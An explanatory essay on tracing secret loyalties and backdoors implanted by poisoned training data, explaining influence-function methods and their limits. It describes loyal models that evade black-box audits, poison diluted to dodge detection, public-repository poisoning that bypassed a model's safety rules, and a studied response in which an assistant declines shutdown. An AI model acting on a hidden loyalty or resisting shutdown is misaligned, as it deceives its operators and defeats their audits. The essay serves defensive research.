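# Tracing a hidden loyalty in an AI model back to its poisoned training data

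## What a secret loyalty is and why its training data might reveal it

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each example in an AI model's training set contributed to a particular behavior of the finished model. Developers want these methods mainly for debugging. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns from more text than any staff could read, so when it behaves oddly, developers need a way to find the text responsible. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar need and emphasizes behaviors that nobody intended.

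A newer worry is that an employee of an AI company, or a spy with an employee's access, might add examples to the training data that make the model secretly serve one person, company or government. Tests of the finished model may not reveal this loyalty. But the examples would still be in the data, and attribution methods might help an investigator find them.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

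*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., ICML 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The paper calls that actor the principal, which could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. If a developer publishes a rule that its model should favor the developer's products, the loyalty isn't secret. Customers and regulators can object to the rule, which leaves the problem to markets and politics.

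As stated, the definition leaves open whether anyone planned the loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the same paper from the research organization Forethought, adds that someone must have caused it intentionally. This matters for attribution because a loyalty that nobody planned did not come from planted examples. The term "secret loyalty" is therefore best reserved for an undisclosed disposition that someone put into a model on purpose.

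Kwon and colleagues sort these loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. It runs from models that act on the loyalty only when the input contains a trigger, such as a password, to models that treat every conversation as a possible opportunity. Action breadth is the freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from one fixed act, such as inserting a particular security flaw into code, to whatever the model judges would help the principal most. Security researchers call a loyalty that is narrow on both dimensions a backdoor. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* warns about a loyalty that is broad on both, where the model pursues its principal's interests all the time, without needing a password, and tries to pass the loyalty on to other AI systems. Banerjee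 and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models of this last kind.

The best-studied examples of secret loyalty come from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), which trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, to favor a certain politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician stood to gain. Auditors who could only converse with the models, and who did not know which politician they favored, could not reliably tell them from unmodified ones.

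### Where an insider could add poison

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to prompts, using a far smaller dataset. In preference training, people or other AI systems compare pairs of responses, and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The stages after pretraining are together called post-training, and they overlap in practice because preference training often uses reinforcement learning.

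Poison means training examples that someone added or altered to implant a behavior the developer did not approve. Banerjee and Aarne consider pretraining data and post-training data the main places to insert it. Outsiders can poison pretraining data because much of it comes from the open web. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data and gave users a way around the model's safety rules. An insider can add examples directly to a fine-tuning set. Lamerton and Roger used fine-tuning to implant the loyalty in their model.

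In preference training, the poison may be false preference labels on honest responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts. *Reasoning traces as a path to data efficient generalization* points out that a clean model will therefore hardly ever produce a loyal act to reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to imitate anything.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* observes that later training may gradually remove a loyalty created by earlier poisoned data, so an investigator has some reason to start with the most recent data. This reason is weakened because developers keep updating frontier models after release, which leaves no clear last stage of training.

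Some attacks involve no training examples. For instance, *Secretly Loyal AIs* lists tampering with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. An attacker with enough access might also edit the model's parameters directly. No attribution method can trace attacks like these to training data.

### The argument for a findable set

Someone who uses data to give a model a secret loyalty chooses the principal and must then teach the loyalty with a specific set of examples. Without those examples, the model would not have the loyalty. Attribution scores estimate this kind of dependence, so if the scores are reasonably accurate, the poisoned examples should rank near the top.

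*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues more broadly that an attacker has to interfere with the training process from outside, at a point the developer controls, and that this leaves traces there, including access logs, altered data and the history of code changes. The essay cites an earlier auditing experiment in which researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden goal, and auditors identified the goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. The experiment is good evidence that data can reveal a hidden goal, but it doesn't show whether influence scores, the numbers that attribution methods assign to examples, would have found the same data.

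Unlike a secret loyalty, unplanned misalignment involves bad aims that no one intended the model to learn, so there is no culprit to identify. The cause may lie in the reward, in how training generalizes, or in many ordinary examples at once. Attribution may still help explain it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) and *Concept Influence* both apply attribution methods to broad misbehavior that arises from narrow fine-tuning.

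Kwon and colleagues also contrast secret loyalties with misalignment of this kind, but on other grounds. They see an advantage for defenders in the fact that a secret loyalty has a specific principal, which an auditor can test for. Their research agenda has five directions: building loyal models for study, testing existing defenses, finding out which attacks are feasible, protecting the monitoring systems themselves, and detecting or removing loyalties after training. Training-data attribution is not one of the five, though it would fit under the last. The data-trail argument is therefore an addition to their case and needs its own support.

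What would tracing a loyalty achieve that detecting it does not? *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* has an answer. A developer that finds the person responsible can dismiss that person, support a prosecution, and train the model again with much better reason to trust the result. Catching one misaligned model brings no such relief, since the next training run may produce another for the same underlying reasons. (The essay concedes that agents of a foreign state are harder to shut out.)

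The argument has two weak points. First, *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that an attacker who knows the defender's methods can keep revising the attack until the model passes, whereas accidental misalignment has no such adversary behind it. Second, an apparent loyalty may not have an attacker behind it. The same essay mentions Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which looked up Musk's views before answering, and suggests that something in training may have made deference to him a useful stand-in for the intended goal. A search for the training data behind a loyalty like that could return examples that nobody planted, and an investigator could mistake them for evidence of deliberate poisoning.

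### How much data a loyalty needs

The amount of poisoned data affects how easily anyone can find it, and opinions differ on how much is needed. Simple backdoors need very little. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

*Reasoning traces as a path to data efficient generalization* gives reasons to expect that a loyalty needs more training data than a backdoor. A backdoor links one cue to one response, but a broadly loyal model has to notice an opportunity, work out what would benefit the principal, and act competently in situations the attacker never foresaw. From examples that pair a situation with a response, a model learns mostly about similar situations. To instill something that works like a goal, the attacker needs many examples, varied enough that memorized patterns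 no longer suffice.

Critics reply that this overstates how much is left to teach. A capable model already has information about who the major governments and companies are, what they want and what would help them. Its pretraining text also includes many propagandists, advertisers and disloyal employees who push an agenda while appearing neutral. On this view, the attacker only has to connect an existing pattern of behavior to a particular name, which might take only a modest number of examples. Part of this reply is compatible with the original argument, since *Reasoning traces* accepts that models have the knowledge. It argues that the difficulty is turning knowledge into a disposition to act, and it leaves open how much data that takes.

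Lamerton and Roger provide the only direct measurement of how hard it is to train a secret loyalty into a model. Under matched training conditions, a backdoor with a fixed trigger reached nearly 100% activation in fewer than 1,000 samples, while a narrow loyalty took hold slowly. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behavior, since the training method was the same. Their training set held 60,237 conversations, though nothing shows that a loyalty needs that many. The result supports the view that loyalties take a lot of poisoned data to train, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters. It may not apply to the strongest current systems. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behavior from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones.

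If the critics are right, attribution has a further difficulty besides the smaller target. Suppose the model learns most of what the loyalty requires during pretraining, and a few hundred planted examples only connect what it has learned. Then legitimate news reports and encyclopedia entries about the principal do contribute to the disloyal behavior, and an accurate method could rank them high. An influence score measures how much a document contributed to a behavior, not whether someone planted it for that purpose.

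### Attribution compared with reading the data

An alternative is content inspection, in which a person, a classifier or another language model reads the training examples and flags suspicious ones. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate samples of training conversations for concern on a scale of one to five. It identified poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the data, although its precision fell as the share shrank. Banerjee and Aarne use the term "data auditing" for filters of this kind combined with records of where data came from.

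Content inspection can run before training starts, needs no access to the model's internals, and doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular behavior first. But an example's effect can be hard to judge from its wording. In two of the three categories of Lamerton and Roger's training set, the model refuses to encourage extreme action, as a decent assistant should. Yet these refusals helped to make the loyalty narrow. When Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model without them, the share of conversations about other politicians in which it correctly stayed inactive fell from 100% to 81%. A reader who judged the refusals one at a time would have had little reason to flag any of them. An attribution method is aimed at the effect on the trained model, which is what matters, but it can only be used after training and for a behavior that someone has already specified.

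### How an investigation would run

An investigator needs a way to make the model show the behavior, access to the training data, and enough computing power.

An investigation starts with a suspicion, perhaps from a colleague's tip, an odd response or a failed audit. It helps a great deal to suspect a particular principal, the one the loyalty serves. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, auditors who knew what activated the loyalty but not the principal could not detect it with any of five questioning techniques. Once they knew the principal, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10 to 17% of attempts on the three main models. Without a tip, an investigator could work through a list of candidates, which *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts at about 25 high-priority names, with 500 to 2,000 more if every insider with access counts. It is wise to run the same tests on a model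 known to be clean, because when auditors knew both the principal and the activating condition, the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of audits before any loyalty training.

The investigator then turns the suspicion into a query, a description of the behavior in a form the method can use. The simplest query is a disloyal response together with the prompt that produced it. If no one can get the model to act disloyally, there is no such response to trace, and the investigator has to describe the loyalty in some other way.

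The method then scores each training example by how much it pushed the model toward the behavior in the query. This requires the data that actually trained the model, because an example missing from the archive gets no score. Scoring also takes a lot of computing power, as Kowal and colleagues note about influence functions, the classic family of attribution methods.

Sorting the examples by score gives a ranking, which has to beat chance by enough to be worth the money. Lamerton and Roger tried poison fractions (the share of the training set that is poisoned) as low as 3.125%. At that fraction, a hundred examples drawn at random would contain about three poisoned ones, so a useful method would put many more than three in its top hundred.

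People then read the examples at the top of the list, which are few enough to inspect carefully. They can check whether the examples share a source, who added them and when, and whether they have any legitimate purpose, none of which a score can show. They can also set aside the honest news reports at this stage.

The last step is a removal test, in which the developer retrains the model without the suspected examples and checks whether the loyalty is gone. For a fair test, the developer also retrains a comparison model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, since any retraining might disturb the behavior. If the loyalty disappears from the first model but survives in the comparison model, that is strong evidence that the suspected examples caused it.

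If the behavior survives in both, the result is much harder to interpret. Suppose an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the ranking caught 700 of them. The remaining 300 are more than the 250 that were enough for a simple backdoor in the Anthropic experiments, so the behavior could well come back after retraining. An investigator who took that result at face value would wrongly conclude that the 700 poisoned documents were harmless.

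## How influence scores are calculated from gradients

The most direct way to learn how a training example affected a model is to retrain the model without it and see how the behavior changes. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, dismissed it as prohibitively slow, even though their models were tiny by current standards. Checking every conversation in Lamerton and Roger's training set this way would take 60,237 fine-tuning runs. A pretraining corpus can hold billions of documents, and nobody repeats a large pretraining run even a few dozen times to answer a question about data.

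Retraining the model with one example removed at a time could mislead an investigator, even with unlimited training runs. If an attacker plants a thousand near-identical examples, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the other 999 remain. A complete accounting would have to test every combination of examples, which takes 2ⁿ training runs for n examples (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, *Bergson*, 2026). Attribution methods instead estimate the effect of leaving out each example alone, and assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of these individual effects.

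### Deriving the influence function

The standard estimate is the influence function, which comes from statistics. Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning researchers' attention.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to lower its loss. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it, so a language model has a low loss on text it assigns a high probability. The gradient of that loss contains one number for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

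The derivation doesn't remove an example outright. It changes the example's weight by a tiny amount and works out how the trained parameters respond. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ. With n training examples and an extra weight ε on z, training minimizes

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

When ε is 0, this is ordinary training. When ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z.

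At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero, since otherwise some small move would lower it further. Now raise ε slightly above 0. The extra term adds a push of ε∇L(z, θ), where ∇ means "the gradient of", and the total is no longer zero. The parameters have to shift until the gradient of the first term has changed by an equal and opposite amount. The Hessian, H, is the table that converts a small shift in the parameters into the resulting change in the gradient. So

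H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss. It has one row and one column for every parameter, and each entry gives how fast the slope of the loss along one parameter changes as another parameter moves. In directions of high curvature, even a small change to the trained model's parameters raises the loss on the training data a lot, while in directions of low curvature the same change barely affects it. Multiplying an example's gradient by the inverse Hessian divides it by the curvature in each direction, so a gradient of the same size moves the model further where the curvature is low. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training examples.

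The last step brings in the query, which here has to be a single number f(θ) that depends smoothly on the parameters, such as the loss on one disloyal response. By the chain rule,

df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The inverse Hessian turns the example's gradient into a movement of the parameters, and the query's gradient turns that movement into a change in behavior. The ᵀ indicates a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient, so extra weight on z shifts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss on z. Multiplying by −1/n, which cancels the minus sign, gives an estimate of the effect of removing z.

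If f is the loss on a disloyal response, a training example that helped cause the response has a negative influence, because giving the example more weight makes the response more likely. Many authors flip the sign so that these examples score positive, but some don't. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. In *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), it means that removing the example should improve the model's performance on the query. An investigator who mixed up the two conventions would look at the wrong end of the ranking and find the examples that most opposed the loyalty.

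### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and always predicts θ. The training targets are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the loss on a target y is ½(θ − y)². Training sets θ to the mean of the targets, which is 1.

The gradient of the loss on a target y is θ − y. At θ = 1, that is 1 for each of the zeros and −3 for the 4. These gradients add up to zero because θ = 1 minimizes the total loss. The Hessian has a single entry, the rate at which the gradient changes with θ, which is 1. If the query is the prediction itself, then f(θ) = θ and its gradient is also 1. The influence of the 4 is then −(1 × 1 × −3) = 3. Removing the 4 means setting ε to −1/4, so the estimated change in the prediction is −1/4 × 3 = −0.75.

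The true change is −1, since a model trained on 0, 0 and 0 predicts 0.

The gap arises because the formula approximates a curve with its tangent line. For any extra weight ε on the 4, the exact answer is θ = (1 + 4ε)/(1 + ε). The formula uses the correct slope at ε = 0, which is 3, but the curve becomes steeper as ε falls toward −1/4. Removing the 4 removes both its gradient and its contribution to the Hessian. The three remaining targets supply only three quarters of the Hessian, so the formula should divide the 4's gradient, of size 0.75, by 0.75. Instead, it divides by the full Hessian, 1.

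For each of the zeros, the formula predicts a change of +0.25, and the true change is +0.33. Every estimate is a quarter smaller than the true change, so the ranking is still right. For a mean of n values, the shortfall is 1/n of the true change, so it shrinks as the dataset grows and would be negligible for a training set as large as Lamerton and Roger's.

This error matters more for groups of examples. If an investigator adds up the scores of a group that makes up a fraction p of the data, the total underestimates the group's effect by the same fraction. The error would be about 3% at Lamerton and Roger's lowest poison fraction, and 50% for a group that makes up half the dataset. These figures hold for a model that computes a mean, and language models add larger errors.

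### Approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which is too many to store, let alone invert. But leaving the Hessian out can give wrong influence scores, as Koh and Liang showed with a simple classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They scored the training images by their influence on one test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt, when in fact many of the 7s hurt.

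"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" uses the Hessian without computing the full matrix. Multiplying the Hessian of one example's loss by a vector takes about as much computation as finding one gradient, and repeating this many times gives the inverse Hessian times the query's gradient. That result can be reused for every training example. The paper tested the method on a handwritten-digit classifier by taking the 500 training images with the largest scores for a misclassified test image and retraining without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes.

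This was still too slow for language models, because it can take thousands of repetitions. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters by replacing the Hessian with a structured approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

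EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately, multiplying a layer's push only by that layer's part of the inverse Hessian. Within a layer, the gradient on each token, or piece of text, is a product of two lists, the signals entering the layer and the gradients with respect to the signals leaving it. As *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) explains, the underlying K-FAC method assumes that these two lists vary independently. The layer's Hessian then splits into two much smaller tables, one for each list. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. The "eigenvalue correction" keeps the directions this split produces but remeasures the curvature along each one from the gradients of individual examples.

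EK-FAC leaves out interactions between layers and assumes an independence that holds only approximately. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) found that the error from the independence assumption was small in controlled tests where the exact curvature could be computed. The approximate and exact results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But even when EK-FAC closely approximates the curvature, the influence scores may not closely match the results of retraining.

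Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study a response in which an AI assistant declined to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top-ranked texts mostly shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same work, reports that a small fraction of the data typically accounts for most of the influence, although no single text contributes much to a response. The study covered only some of the parameters, searched only part of the pretraining data, and left out fine-tuning.

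### Cheaper scores: TracIn, TRAK and cosine similarity

Most of the methods that need less compute keep the two gradients but combine them differently. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) describes TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC as normalized dot products of gradients.

TracIn leaves out the Hessian and instead estimates how a single training step changes the loss on the query. If the model takes a step on example z with learning rate η (the size of the step), its parameters change by −η∇L(z, θ), and the loss on the query changes by about −η times the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient. TracIn computes this dot product at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and adds up the results. When the two gradients point the same way, learning the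 example also lowered the loss on the query.

TracIn leaves out how later training changes the effect of each step. In the four-number example, suppose the model trains with a learning rate of 0.1. Each later step pulls the prediction back toward the mean and shrinks any earlier shift by 10%, so a push given 20 steps before the end has faded to 12% of its original size. TracIn counts that push in full, so it may overstate the influence of early poison if later training has mostly erased its effect. If the same example pushes at every step and training runs long enough, the faded pushes add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1, which is the inverse Hessian in this example, so the influence function can be read as a shortcut to that sum.

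TracIn's justification also assumes plain gradient descent, while developers almost always train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that carries momentum from step to step and rescales each parameter's update. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this mismatch reduces accuracy. They used a related method that, unlike TracIn, tracks how each example's effect on the parameters carries through later training steps. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the rank correlation between the method's scores and the real effects of removing examples was 0.37 when the scores were calculated for plain gradient descent and 0.73 when they were calculated for AdamW. A correlation of 1 means the scores put the examples in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation. Both correlations were higher at lower learning rates,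 but the gap remained.

TRAK shortens each gradient from billions of numbers to a few thousand by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves dot products, so gradients that pointed in similar directions still do afterwards. TRAK then estimates curvature from the shortened gradients, which takes a table with thousands of rows rather than billions, and it usually averages over several trained models. The projection also adds noise. Two unrelated gradients projected to k numbers have an accidental cosine similarity of about 1/√k, which is 0.016 for k = 4,000, one of the settings in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). A real connection weaker than this can go undetected.

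Whether projection makes influence scores less accurate depends on the model. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared EK-FAC with and without projection by correlating each version's scores with the actual effect of removing single training sequences. On GPT-2, the correlation was 0.70 with projection and 0.66 without. On OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, projection lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.30.

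Cosine similarity corrects for examples with unusually large gradients. A garbled or surprising document can have a very large gradient, and so a high dot product with almost any query. If the query's gradient has length 1, an example with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 has a dot product of 2.0, while an example with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 has a dot product of 0.9. The loosely related example ranks higher until the dot products are divided by the gradient lengths. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) makes a similar correction for the same reason, and TrackStar, a method built for large pretraining datasets, combines the correction with random projection and a curvature estimate.

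Cosine similarity may also help find poisoned examples that the model has learned thoroughly. By the end of training, the loss on such an example may be close to zero, with a gradient close to zero as well. A raw dot product would then rank the example low, even if it strongly influenced the model earlier in training.

But the length of a gradient is sometimes informative. In the four-number example, with one parameter, cosine similarity gives −1 for the 4 and +1 for each zero, so the 4 no longer stands out as the most influential target. Cosine scores can also rank training examples but can't estimate how much removing them would change the behavior.

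Whether these shortcuts work well enough depends on the task. *Under the Influence* (2026) trained models on filtered data so that the relevant examples were known, then compared three methods in pretraining. K-FAC was the most consistent, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was always the weakest. In fine-tuning, the gap can be small. When Paulo and colleagues used scores to decide which examples of bad advice to remove, EK-FAC changed the model's behavior only slightly more than cosine similarity did, even though their version of cosine similarity used a single checkpoint and reduced each module's gradients to 256 dimensions (a module is a component of the network). They used cosine similarity for most of their models because it was much faster.

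### Why the derivation fails for neural networks

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single best set of parameters, and that the loss curves upward in every direction from there. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains why neither assumption holds for a modern neural network. Many different settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, and developers stop training before the gradient reaches zero. In some directions the loss is flat, so inverting the Hessian means dividing by zero. In others the loss curves downward, and the formula can then move the parameters in the wrong direction.

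Researchers usually fix this by replacing the Hessian with a related table, the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no downward curvature for the losses that language models use. They then add a small positive constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so that no direction is completely flat. With these changes the formula always gives a result, but it measures something different from what the original formula was meant to measure.

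*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) identified what the repaired formula estimates, and Grosse and colleagues adopted its account. The formula estimates what would happen if someone slightly adjusted the finished model to put more or less weight on one example, with a penalty for moving far from its current parameters and its current predictions on the training data. This is called the proximal Bregman response function. The formula does not estimate the result of training the model from scratch without the example.

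This difference could be a serious problem for tracing a loyalty. Suppose early poisoned examples taught the model to recognize opportunities to help its principal, and everything it learned later built on that ability. Training without those examples might have produced a very different model, but giving them slightly less weight may barely change the finished one. Grosse and colleagues expected their scores to miss changes of this kind, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network. They tested how closely EK-FAC matched the small adjustment, but left open how well the adjustment represents real training.

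Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, where influence functions did poorly on most of their tasks. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, to fine-tuning runs that may not have converged, and to the method's reliance on parameter changes, which may not produce matching changes in behavior. Their conclusion is too sweeping, because filtering by approximate scores did change how Paulo and colleagues' retrained models behaved. But their results are a good reason not to trust a score that nobody has checked by retraining.

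### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these assumptions by calculating each example's effect on the actual training run. A training run is a long chain of updates, each calculated from the model's previous state and the weights of the examples in that batch. If every update is smooth, the chain rule applies to the whole run.

MAGIC starts with the gradient of the query for the finished model and goes backward through training one update at a time. At each update, it reloads the model's state and the batch, computes how a small change in each example's weight would have affected the query through that update, and works out how the query depends on the state just before it. When it reaches the start of training, it adds up each example's contributions to get the exact derivative of the query with respect to that example's weight. This derivative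 accounts for AdamW's momentum and for how the effects of early updates fade. MAGIC doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum, and it doesn't need to invert a Hessian.

To test the scores, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups of training examples, retrained, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score. When they removed 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.97 on an instruction-tuned language model with two billion parameters, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

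MAGIC also outperforms EK-FAC and TrackStar in two later benchmarks. These benchmarks test SOURCE as well, a compromise that divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

| Method | Quirke and colleagues: GPT-2, groups removed | Liu and colleagues: GPT-2, single sequences removed | Liu and colleagues: OLMo-3-7B, single sequences removed |
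|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.83 | did not fit |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.77 | did not fit |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The same method can score poorly in one column and fairly well in the next. Liu and colleagues' training run lasted only 16 updates at a low learning rate, which probably kept the model close to where the approximations hold. A method's accuracy on one training run is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

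MAGIC is accurate, but each query needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as the original run. It also requires reproducing that run exactly, with the same data order and random choices, so an outsider who has only the finished model can't use MAGIC to study how the developer trained it. Standard training recipes also aren't always smooth enough. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the data from those steps get no score. MAGIC's prediction is still a straight-line estimate, like the one in the four-number example, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom saw a decline by the time they removed 20%.

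MAGIC can also fail on long training runs. Lee and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then tried to apply MAGIC to all 30,518 steps. The quantity MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run. Standard 32-bit numbers only go up to about 10³⁸, so almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

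The method worked far better over short stretches of training. On a 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues scored only the examples in a window of 100 steps and got correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Deng and colleagues' analysis may explain why. Every step adds a small error, so the total error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between an example and the end of training. The method might therefore give reliable scores when an investigator suspects a brief fine-tuning stage, but in its current form it would not do so for a search of all of pretraining.

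Lee and colleagues also compared rankings of the same examples across training runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimizer. The correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, so a high rank in one run did not predict a high rank in another. Broad patterns did persist, with worked arithmetic examples and simple number facts overrepresented at both extremes of the ranking in run after run. Retraining with a new random seed shows what a different model would have learned, so a removal test that does this may fail to confirm a single document's score even when that score was right for the original model. Removing a whole group of suspected documents is a more reliable test.

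Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full differentiation that time and equipment allow. This is easier when training updates only a small set of added parameters, known as an adapter, and they used one to run MAGIC on a seven-billion-parameter model. The computation required per query need not rule out MAGIC for tracing a loyalty either, because one backward pass can trace any weighted combination of queries, a fact Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. An investigator with a hundred disloyal responses could average their losses and trace them all in a single pass, though the scores would apply to the average and not to any one response.

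## Describing a suspected loyalty so that the method can search for it

When a chatbot gets a fact wrong, the query f is easy to choose, because the investigator has the wrong answer and can use the probability the model assigns to it. Choosing f is harder for a secret loyalty, because the model may behave well in every conversation the investigator thinks to try.

### A loyalty that audits seldom bring out

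Lamerton and Roger's models, which encourage extremist users to act for one politician's benefit, are the natural test case. They measured how reliably this happens using new conversations from a language model that had no part in writing the training data. They also tested three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model whose training data was only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poison.

| Model | Activates when it should | Stays inactive when the user is not extreme | Stays inactive when another politician would benefit | Best audit technique, principal unknown | Best audit technique, principal known |
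|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 17% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poison | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poison | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poison | 55.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The audit columns cover five fixed techniques, with 30 responses for each. Auditors asked the model about its loyalty, wrote the first words of its answer, gave it a supposedly private scratchpad, dropped the chat format, or let it write the user's messages too. Even when auditors had the principal's name, the five techniques together succeeded in at most 6% of attempts on any model.

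Apparent confessions were also unreliable. Across all the audits, an AI judge flagged 106 responses as revealing the loyalty, but human reviewers confirmed only 71. Models often invent a hidden loyalty when an auditor presses them for one, so an investigator who used a confession as the query might trace a loyalty the model made up.

An investigator could suspect the right politician in the right circumstances and still have no disloyal response to trace. Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor, a language model that plays the part of a user, both the principal and the activating condition. The auditor brought out the loyalty in 40 to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, but in only 0, 3 and 0 out of 20 with the diluted ones. Yet the diluted models were disloyal in more than half of the test conversations.

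To dilute the poison, Lamerton and Roger added ordinary conversations to the dataset while keeping the amount of poison roughly constant. The three versions therefore test the effect of a larger dataset but not of less poison. The differences between their activation rates are within sampling error.

Content inspection did better than the audits. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random transcripts from each diluted dataset, with no hint that a loyalty might be involved. At 12.5% poison, five of the seven transcripts it gave the highest concern rating were poisoned (71%). At 6.25%, three of five were (60%), and at 3.125%, one of three (33%). Precision fell, but its advantage over random selection grew from about six times to about eleven. The counts are tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33% figure is 6% to 79%. At the lowest fraction, the monitor probably missed most of the poisoned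 transcripts in its sample.

Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged transcript is enough to start an investigation. It could also give investigators a query to search with, because a blatant transcript names the politician and includes a disloyal response they can use. When the poison is this obvious, attribution would mainly be useful for finding the other poisoned transcripts.

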